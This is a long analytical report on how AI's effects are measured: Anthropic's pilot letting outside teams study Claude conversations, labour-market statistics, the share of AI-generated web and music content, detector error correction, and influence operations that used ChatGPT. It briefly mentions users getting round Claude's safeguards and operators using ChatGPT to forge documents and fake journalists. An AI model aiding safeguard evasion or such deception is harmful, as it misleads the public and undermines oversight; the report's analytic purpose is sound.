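In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams study its data, in a pilot it believes was the first of its kind at an AI company. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (26 August 2026) describes the pilot. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people and Claude divide up work. Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while using Claude. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much time programmers save.

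Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The contracts let the company review the results on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish whatever they found, including results that embarrassed Anthropic.

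These terms are good, but the researchers were not fully independent. Anthropic chose teams it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs and had the final say on what data to share. The samples included no business accounts, and METR's sample came only from individual users who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data. Anthropic also edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, mainly those that described how people had got round its safeguards. It told the researchers each time and gave a reason. These changes are too small to affect most results, but they would matter to someone studying misuse.

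More seriously, results depended heavily on how a researcher worded a question. If a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will give one even where there is nothing to judge. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a researcher asks for each user's attitude to running, and Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they must prefer sitting down. Similarly, if asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a problem in all of them. The remedy is to allow "nothing notable" as an answer.

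Anthropic's staff deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the original text. But WildChat conversations are more casual and creative than those on Claude, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

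Nobody could then check the failures against the conversations, because the tool is designed to prevent people from reading them. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes errors hard to catch. It withheld one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading descriptions. The suspicion may well have been right, but neither Oxford nor Anthropic could confirm it by reading the conversations.

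Two runs on the same data will also produce different clusters, so a cluster that grows between two studies may not reflect any change in behaviour. The instructions for naming clusters favour clear descriptions of harm, and Claude tends to exaggerate, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises researchers to estimate how common a harm is by counting answers to multiple-choice questions, rather than by using the clusters. This advice is sound, but it also suits Anthropic, which can cite it in response to any alarming cluster.

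METR had the best opportunity to check its estimates against outside data. Its study uses Claude to estimate how long each programming task would have taken without AI, so METR compared estimates of this kind with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, which is encouraging but shows only that Claude tends to give higher estimates for longer tasks. If Claude doubled every true time, the correlation would be perfect and the apparent saving would still be far too large. Comparisons between models are safer because a constant error would largely cancel out. METR made such a comparison, and its preliminary finding is that newer Claude models seem to save people more time than older ones.

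Privacy held up well when Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published clusters. They identified nobody, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, the company plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will protect people better but also hide rarer uses. Since any new use of AI starts out rare, new uses will probably take longer to show up in future studies.

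### A conflict of interest without an alternative

Anthropic sells the product whose usefulness it measures. It picks the questions, writes the definitions, uses its own model to do the grading, and decides when to publish. It gains if readers conclude that Claude is used everywhere and that people who delegate to it prosper. Goodger and Wierzbicka's complaint about firms that benefit from a sense of inevitability applies directly to Anthropic.

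There is little sign that Anthropic has doctored its figures. It has published a success rate below 50% for API tasks, more than doubled the lower end of its estimate for how long US states will take to converge, and pointed out most of the weaknesses described above. Selective publication is the greater worry, because outsiders don't know which analyses Anthropic ran but chose not to publish.

For now, AI companies' records are the only large-scale evidence of what people ask AI to do. Public collections of conversations such as WildChat are unrepresentative, and government surveys reach non-users but can't distinguish a 13-round conversation from a single prompt.

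The pilot let people outside the company choose the questions, but left Claude's labels unchecked. An outside auditor could check them by hand-labelling a few thousand conversations from users who consent and publishing how often Claude's labels agree. Anthropic already does this on a small scale with the chats that users submit as feedback. If the auditor repeated the check whenever Anthropic changed its labelling model, readers could also see how much of each jump in the series came from the new model.

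## Jobs and output: what economic statistics can detect

AI companies' records don't show whom firms stopped hiring or paying, so evidence on jobs has to come from payrolls, surveys and national accounts. People often confuse three things that these sources measure. *Adoption* means that a firm or a person uses AI. *Task exposure* means that AI could do some of the tasks in a job, whether or not the employer uses it. An *effect* is a change in employment, pay or output caused by AI. Only measuring an effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. A bank may use AI every day and employ thousands of clerks whose tasks AI could do, yet have cut 200 of them only because it closed some branches.

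### Adoption depends on the question

The US Census Bureau sends its business survey to 200,000 firms every two weeks, rotating through a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). Until October 2025, the survey asked whether the firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A plumber who used ChatGPT only to write adverts could truthfully answer no. In November, the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the measured adoption rate jumped from about 10% to 17% (St. Louis Fed, *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, 2026).

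Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, coordinates a survey across 32 countries that shows how much the old wording missed. Firms get a list of eight AI technologies and report whether they use any of them for any purpose. About 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European pattern to the American rate of 7% in early 2025 and estimated that about 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose, roughly the Dutch level.

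The new American wording produced only half that figure. The European list may explain much of the remaining gap, since a manager who answers no to a question about "artificial intelligence" may remember the company's phone line when the list mentions speech recognition.

The Census Bureau's new question about AI use is better, but adopting it ended the old series. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, recounts a conversation between a Ramp economist and a Census economist who had opposed the change because it meant starting again. Ramp's economist supported it because back-office uses count too. Both are right, and the Bureau could have linked the two series by asking part of the panel the old question for a few more months.

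Growth since then is easier to trust because the wording has stayed the same. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the rate for all businesses rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026. Willison calculates that the rate among firms with at least 250 employees had reached 40.7% by October.

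Other sources put adoption much higher. Payment records in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) show that more than half of businesses pay for AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Source | What counts as adoption | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census, October 2025 | Used AI to produce goods or services | About 10% |
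| Census, November 2025 | Used AI in any business function | 17% |
| Census, around the end of September 2026 | Used AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| Payment records, September 2026 | Paid for an AI product or service | More than half |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |

A reader could use almost any of these figures to argue that AI is spreading slowly or quickly. They are weak evidence about jobs, because they count a firm once whether one trainee uses a chatbot or software handles every customer complaint. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

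### What a task-exposure score measures

Most employment trackers rank occupations by theoretical task exposure. The usual score comes from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic explains it in its 2026 study of the labour market. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. A job with ten equally long tasks, of which four score 1, two score 0.5 and four score 0, averages 0.5.

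The theoretical exposure score does not account for law or habit. Authorising drug refills for pharmacies scores 1, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. In computer and mathematical jobs, theoretical task exposure was 94%, while observed task exposure was 33%.

Economists' rankings of jobs by vulnerability have been wrong before. Anthropic cites a prominent study that judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to being moved abroad; a decade later, most of them had grown healthily. Anthropic compared its own measure with the government's job forecasts to 2034, which are also predictions, not outcomes. Forecast growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten-point increase in observed task exposure, but had no correlation with the theoretical score alone.

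Different AI exposure scores measure different things, such as how well a task suits machine learning, how much a job relies on abilities that AI has, or what people ask Microsoft's Copilot to do. A tracker's result could therefore depend on which score it uses. The best-known payroll study tested five alternatives and got similar results with each.

### Payrolls: the young workers nobody hired

That study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. The three Stanford economists use records from the payroll company ADP. In their main sample, they follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They rank occupations by theoretical task exposure, divide them into fifths and compare employment by age.

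The study finds no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

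The study's earlier versions had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to whole firms. The 19% figure doesn't include that adjustment. By the newer measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in a year, not the six points that separate 13% from 19%.

Firms opened the gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave them, by at least as much as those in the least exposed jobs, whereas mass dismissals would have made departures more likely. The decline in young people's employment is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, with no similar decline where they mostly use it as a collaborator.

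Interest rates are one rival explanation, because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work is another, since it may make juniors harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations by adjusting for features of each occupation. The table shows how much further employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, in a sample of firms going back to 2018.

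| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

A gap smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the result, partly because the most rate-sensitive jobs, such as construction, have little task exposure. The measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and works best for industries that make goods, so it may miss some effects on office work. Adjusting for remote work changes the result a little more. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explains much of the pattern in data from online profiles and job adverts, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this with payroll records.

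Education is the most serious problem. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the result is no longer clearly different from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, such as the pandemic's damage to students' learning. The paper responds that AI may have its effect through education, because language models are best at the formal knowledge that universities teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the paper is trying to measure. The paper also finds that in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. This is a good response, but it doesn't show how much of the 19% is due to AI.

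A return to normal after the pandemic hiring boom explains at most part of the decline in the most exposed occupations. These occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss, complete by late 2022, reversed the boom. The other 17 took young workers in these jobs below their 2018–19 position, which a simple return to normal would not have done.

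The sample may also be unusual. ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical firms, and their staff have higher task exposure. The study repeats the comparison for 2022 to 2024 with the Census Bureau's large annual household survey and finds a gap of 2.2 points instead of 13.2, and the true gap could be zero. Within professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are close, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the household survey shows that young people's employment grew faster in the exposed occupations.

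Part of this disagreement comes from a change in the survey's weights after the Bureau revised its estimates of immigration. Without weights, the survey's gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points. The paper acknowledges that the size of the gap "appears specific to the ADP sample" and warns that some of the missing jobs may have moved to firms outside it. The 19% figure is therefore good evidence about the firms in the sample but only a rough guide to young workers in general.

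### Households: who is out of work

Anthropic's economists used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the American unemployment rate, to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed task exposure to AI with the 30% who had none. The difference between the two groups' unemployment rates has not changed detectably since late 2022. In July 2026 Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory still found no deterioration for the exposed group relative to the other, according to Fortune (2026). This result does not support the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI is becoming a general substitute for labour.

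Unemployment is a poor measure of a hiring slowdown, though, because the survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. A graduate who has never worked doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, however long she searches. Anthropic acknowledges this, so it also followed young people from month to month to see who started new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which they started jobs in the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level. The fall is only just statistically significant, and the survey may record job changes inaccurately. But the fall is consistent with the payroll data, and workers over 25 show no similar decline.

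Two September 2026 studies of graduates seem to conflict. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the same household survey for June to August 2026 and found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates whose degree subjects were most exposed to AI.

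Both can be true. Fairlie and Wu's main figures cover all recent graduates, and an average across them can hide losses in one group of subjects. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café also counts as employed, though she earns less than she would in a computing job. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

This also helps explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in pay. They track base salaries in each occupation, which stay the same if a bank hires half as many junior analysts but pays them the same as before.

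### The mix of occupations, and what managers report

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for disruption across the whole economy by tracking the share of workers in each occupation. It compares how fast those shares have changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast they changed after computers and the internet arrived. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that in 2025 the lab found the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster than in the earlier periods, and that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The proportions of workers in jobs whose tasks have high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

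This method can't detect changes within an occupation. If software firms replace every departing 23-year-old with a 40-year-old, the number of programmers stays the same. The researchers reply that they are looking for large disruptions, and admit that they might miss small ones. Their finding is solid for that purpose. It rules out a large reshuffling of American jobs and is compatible with the entire Stanford result.

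Governments also survey firms. In a supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 2.3% of responding firms reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

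To answer this question, managers have to imagine the same firm without AI. A manager who closed an office and gave its work to software can do that, but one who didn't advertise two junior posts because the team was coping may well answer "no change", even if AI is the reason it was coping. These surveys are therefore better at detecting dismissals than jobs that were never advertised, but most of the evidence so far concerns unadvertised jobs.

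### How large a loss has to be

If an occupation has 1% of all jobs and loses a tenth of them, total employment growth is 0.1 percentage points lower. In the US, where roughly 160 million people work, that occupation would have 1.6 million workers and lose 160,000.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the household survey's estimate of the monthly change in employment has a margin of error of about 600,000 jobs in either direction, at 90% confidence. Even if the whole loss happened in one month, it would be only about a quarter of that margin. The occupation would have to lose well over a third of its jobs in a month to move total employment by more than the margin. Spread over two years, the loss would be fewer than 7,000 jobs a month.

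The fall in young workers' employment in the payroll study would be just as hard to detect in a national total. Young workers make up less than 10% of the sample, and in November 2022 about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in their employment in those occupations reduced the age group's employment by about 6%, and so reduced employment across all ages by less than 0.6%. The fall happened over 43 months, during which total employment grew by 6%.

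Looking directly at the affected group helps, but it leaves fewer respondents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the monthly household survey very noisy once they split it by both age and occupation. Anthropic pooled data from its whole study period and estimated that it could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the unemployment rate of exposed workers relative to others. It could therefore detect a white-collar recession that doubled their unemployment rate from 3% to 6%. A half-point rise, or one more person out of work for every 200 in the group, would go undetected.

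A larger group solves the sampling problem but makes it harder to identify the cause. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which puts US white-collar employment about 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. That gap is too large to be sampling error. But employment has fallen by only about 700,000 since April 2023, so at least half of the missing jobs never existed. They count as missing only if white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

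### What national accounts leave out

GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If a household stops paying a tax adviser $200 and uses a free chatbot instead, GDP falls by $200, even though the tax return still gets done. With a $20 subscription, it falls by $180. If the chatbot improves greatly at the same price, real output rises only if statisticians adjust the price index for quality, and they have no agreed unit of quality for a chatbot's answers. GDP can therefore understate what people gain from AI, and sometimes fall because of changes that benefit them.

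The opposite problem is that GDP can stay the same while people lose their income. Suppose an insurer replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 with an AI service that costs $10,000, and charges its customers the same as before. Wages fall by $50,000, the insurer's profit rises by $40,000, and the AI company receives $10,000, so total income and GDP are unchanged. If the AI company is foreign, its $10,000 counts as an import, and the country's GDP falls by that amount.

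National accounts split income into pay and profits, so they would eventually show a large enough shift between the two. But the split doesn't identify AI as the cause, and it can hide a shift among workers. Much of what AI engineers receive in company shares counts as pay, so a few very large incomes can hold up labour's share of GDP while thousands of clerks lose their incomes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which publishes monthly updates of the payroll study, is also building measures of productivity and "value creation", but these are much harder to observe than payrolls.

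These figures also arrive late. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter and revises it in the following two months. Each year it also revises the figures for several past years, using fuller records of income. A shift of half a point from wages to profits could appear in one release and vanish in a later one. An analyst would need several years of revised data to be confident of the shift, years after the clerks had lost their jobs.

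### Which series moves first

Job adverts should change first, because firms advertise before they hire. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of adverts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. But adverts are volatile. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in adverts between the most and least exposed occupations was 40% in July and 29% in September. AI also makes adverts easy to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers now post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

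Payroll data on the hiring of young workers are the earliest series that deserves much trust. They were already diverging when the unemployment rate and the mix of occupations showed no effect, and neither shows a clear one more than a year after the first Stanford paper. Labour's share of GDP will probably be the last to change.

The lab argues in its *Canaries Dashboard* that some groups of workers can be a leading indicator for the whole labour market. For that to be true, employment among older workers would have to follow the same trend, and so far it hasn't. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10% between late 2022 and June 2026.

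## Synthetic content: how much is made and how much is seen

Observatories of online content try to track what people read, watch and listen to, which payrolls and national accounts don't cover. They most often publish the share of content that AI made. This share doesn't measure influence. It would rise a lot if AI produced a million spam articles that nobody opened, but hardly at all if one forged document appeared on the evening news.

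That share is the *supply* of machine-made content. Its *reach* is how many people see it, or how often, and its *effect* is what it does to their beliefs. To get from supply to reach, an analyst has to weight each item by its audience:

reach-weighted share = views of machine-made items ÷ views of all items

Let *s* be the machine-made share of items, and suppose that a machine-made item gets *k* times as many views as a human-made one on average. Then:

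reach-weighted share = *sk* ÷ (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

If half of all items are machine-made and each gets a fiftieth of the usual audience, the reach-weighted share is about 2%.

### Music: half of uploads, a sliver of listening

Music is the clearest case because a streaming service has data on both the tracks it receives and the tracks people play. Deezer, a service based in Paris, has used software since early 2025 to identify fully AI-generated tracks. It now receives nearly 90,000 of them a day, according to an October company press release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Earlier figures come from Michigan Public (2025), Deezer (2025) and The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

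| | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Nearly 30,000 | About 20% | |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | Over 34% | |
| April 2026 | About 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The November and April figures both imply roughly 95,000 non-AI tracks a day, so the AI share rose because there was more AI music. AI music's share of streams seems not to have changed, but the published range is too wide to confirm this. The share could have tripled from 1% to 3% without changing the range.

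Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it excludes such streams from royalty payments. If the same proportion holds now, genuine plays of AI tracks are only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low figure is partly the result of its own policy and does not show that listeners have tried AI music and rejected it. The Star reports that AI-generated bands on Spotify collect millions of streams without telling listeners how the music was made.

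The comparison also sets one day's uploads against streams of the whole catalogue, including decades of older songs. Suppose that tracks uploaded since January 2025 get a tenth of all streams and that AI made a third of those tracks. Even if AI tracks were as popular as other new ones, they would get about 3% of streams. Deezer could correct for this by publishing the AI share of streams among tracks uploaded in the same month.

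AI music seems much more widespread if we count people instead of plays. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one AI track in their playlists. But a single track is enough to count, so the figure is compatible with AI music making up a tiny share of listening. If each person had 500 tracks and every track had a 0.17% chance of being AI-generated, about 57% of people would have at least one.

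In the same release, 74% of streaming users surveyed thought they had no such tracks. The survey and the playlist data cover different people, but if both percentages held for one group, at least 31% of that group would be wrong. Asking listeners is therefore a poor way to measure reach.

Deezer's numbers have two other weaknesses. First, its researchers acknowledged in 2025 that the detector recognised songs only from certain tools and that people could get around it, according to Michigan Public. Deezer has since extended the detector. Second, the company sells licences for the detector, so it benefits if the rest of the industry worries about AI music. Still, Deezer publishes both how much AI music is uploaded and how much is played, and no source on AI-generated text is as good.

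### Text: a quarter of web pages

The most careful estimate of AI-generated content on the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. For each snapshot, they chose websites, making sure to include enough of the best-connected ones, then drew pages at random from each site. They scored the pages with AI detectors, corrected for the detectors' errors and reweighted the results to match the whole archive.

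In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. On .com sites it was nearly 30%, compared with about 6% on American government and university sites.

Other estimates of how much content is synthetic range from 9% to nearly half. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, checked articles from the websites of 1,500 newspapers. Visokay and colleagues also summarise a study of the Internet Archive by Dolezal and others, and one by the marketing firm Graphite.

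| Study | What it sampled | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in Common Crawl, old and new, in any language | Open version of Pangram, plus Binoculars for pages with English | About 24% written or edited by AI, August 2026 |
| Graphite | New English-language articles in Common Crawl | Average of detector scores | Nearly half mainly AI-generated, early 2026 |
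| Dolezal and others | New English-language pages in the Internet Archive, one per site | Pangram | About 35% AI-generated or AI-assisted, mid-2025 |
| Russell and colleagues | 186,000 new articles from American newspapers | Pangram | About 9% partly or fully AI-generated, summer 2025 |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because Graphite and Dolezal studied new pages, while the 24% covers everything online, including pages written long before ChatGPT. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had been roughly stable since early 2025, but the share of all pages can keep rising because new pages contain a higher share of AI text than existing ones. An observatory that switched from one measure to the other would wrongly report a large change.

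None of the four figures measures how many people see AI content. In the newspaper study, AI text was more common in small local outlets, so it probably made up less than 9% of what people read. But Russell and colleagues found that opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as news articles from the same papers. Those pieces have large audiences, but a count of articles gives them no extra weight. Readers can't easily adjust for this themselves, because most articles don't disclose AI use. In a check of 200 flagged newspaper articles, about 95% had no disclosure.

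Visokay and colleagues come closer to measuring reach by using PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. The score estimates how much of their time someone clicking links at random would spend on the site. AI text was least common on the best-connected sites (11.6% of pages) and most common on the least connected (27.5%), such as those of a dog-walking service and a roofing contractor. Weighting the six tiers of sites by their average PageRank over the whole period, instead of by their number of pages, gives an AI-text share of between 16% and 21%.

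That is a modest reduction from 24%, but PageRank is a crude proxy for an audience. People also use search engines and apps, and return to sites they like. WordPress.org is in the top tier, probably because so many sites built with its software link to it, but few people spend much time reading it.

This estimate is the best available, but it leaves out social media posts, where many people are most likely to come across a stranger's claims about politics. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login, and many large platforms block it. Detectors also do badly on short texts. The open Pangram model needs at least 50 words, and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters. They say their results don't apply to social platforms.

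### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

All these estimates depend on software that makes mistakes, and even a low error rate can greatly inflate an estimate when AI content is rare. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 pages, and a detector catches 95% of AI text (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of human text (its false-positive rate). It would flag 95 AI pages and 198 human ones, 293 in total. The published share would be 2.93%, almost three times the true 1%, and about two-thirds of the flagged pages would be human work.

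An analyst who knows both error rates can undo this:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here, that is (0.0293 − 0.02) ÷ (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.0093 ÷ 0.93 = 0.01, or 1%.

The correction doesn't show which pages AI wrote, and it fails if the error rates have changed since they were measured. If the false-positive rate has risen to 3%, the detector flags 3.92% of pages and the formula gives 2.1%, twice the true share.

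New models cause a different error. Suppose the true share rises from 20% to 30% while sensitivity falls from 95% to 64% because newer models write in ways the detector has not learned to recognise. The detector flags 20.6% of pages both times, so the corrected estimate stays at 20%. Graphite's stable share could be a real plateau, but this kind of error could also partly explain it.

Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on real web pages by testing detectors on pages from before 2022. There was hardly any AI text online then, so they could treat nearly every flag as a mistake. They had set the open Pangram model to wrongly flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the old pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. They then ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two,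 neither of which was among the 1,593 flagged by the open model. This is strong evidence that the open model's flags were errors, and that error rates measured on a test collection can be badly wrong on other text.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a list of real web pages known to be AI-written. The researchers used test collections instead, where the open Pangram model caught between 66% and 100% of English AI text, depending on the collection. In other languages, it caught 36% of AI texts, which came from models of about 2023. Their statistical model lets sensitivity change once after 2021 and then holds it constant. They acknowledge that the data can't separate a later change in sensitivity from a change in the amount of AI text.

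The published range of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore too narrow to trust. The second detector, Binoculars, adds almost no information. The researchers estimated that it was about as likely to flag a human-written web page as an AI-written one, which puts the denominator of the correction formula close to zero. The estimate rests mainly on one detector, though the broad finding of a steep rise since 2022 would hold even if it were off by a fairly large amount.

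Text that a person and an AI have both worked on has no single correct label, so lowering detectors' error rates can't settle whether to count it as AI content. In one collection of such essays, the model had typically produced about three-quarters of the text. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of the essays and Binoculars flagged 34%, and neither is simply wrong. As more people write this way, the measured share of "AI content" will depend increasingly on how much editing an observatory decides to count.

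### Election deepfakes and influence operations

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that *WIRED* collected in 2024 and judged that about half had no deceptive purpose. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year. Many people had expected deepfakes to deceive voters on a large scale, and these findings are reassuring about how much deceptive content was made. But both count only items that somebody noticed, and a convincing fake that millions of people saw would count the same as one that nobody shared.

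In its reports on covert influence operations, OpenAI tries to assess reach with the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far a campaign has spread beyond the accounts that started it. Category 1 is activity on one platform that doesn't spread. Category 2 covers several platforms, with little sign that real people picked the content up. None of the operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report rated above Category 2, according to The Decoder. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator who devised the scale before joining the company, said that AI helped propagandists produce and translate more material but didn't solve the problem of getting it in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024).

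A rating is based mostly on what anyone can see on the platform. One network's 50 YouTube videos with an AI newsreader averaged 5,100 views. The network's main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts got more than four retweets. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. But public counts can mislead. In another operation, an account with 17,000 followers was created in 2014, posted for three days, then posted nothing until 2024. OpenAI thinks someone probably hijacked it, so its followers may never have chosen to follow the propaganda.

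OpenAI described two larger operations on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Iranian one used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the US-Iran conflict. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, and that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The follower count is an upper limit on a potential audience, and OpenAI's figures don't show how many followers opened an article.

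The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre's local staff wrote much of its published material themselves and apparently did not know who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to forge leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

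In one case, the operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a forged email from the education authorities, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI warns that the operators sometimes claimed successes that weren't theirs, so their internal reports are poor evidence of impact.

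The reach-weighted share would also understate the forgery's reach. The email was one item with a small audience. The newspaper stories had a much larger audience, but journalists presumably wrote them, so a perfect AI detector would correctly classify them as human-written. To measure the forgery's reach, an observatory would have to trace the claim from one outlet to the next, whoever wrote each version. OpenAI could do this partly because it had the operators' conversations with ChatGPT. It can't do this for propagandists who use another company's model or run one on their own computers, so the roughly 30 operations it has exposed are not a representative sample.

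None of this measures the effect on beliefs either. An official denial shows that a government took a claim seriously, but perhaps nobody else believed it, or perhaps most people who heard the claim heard it through the denial. To estimate the effect, researchers would first need to know who saw the claim, then compare their beliefs with those of similar people who didn't.

### Who can count the views

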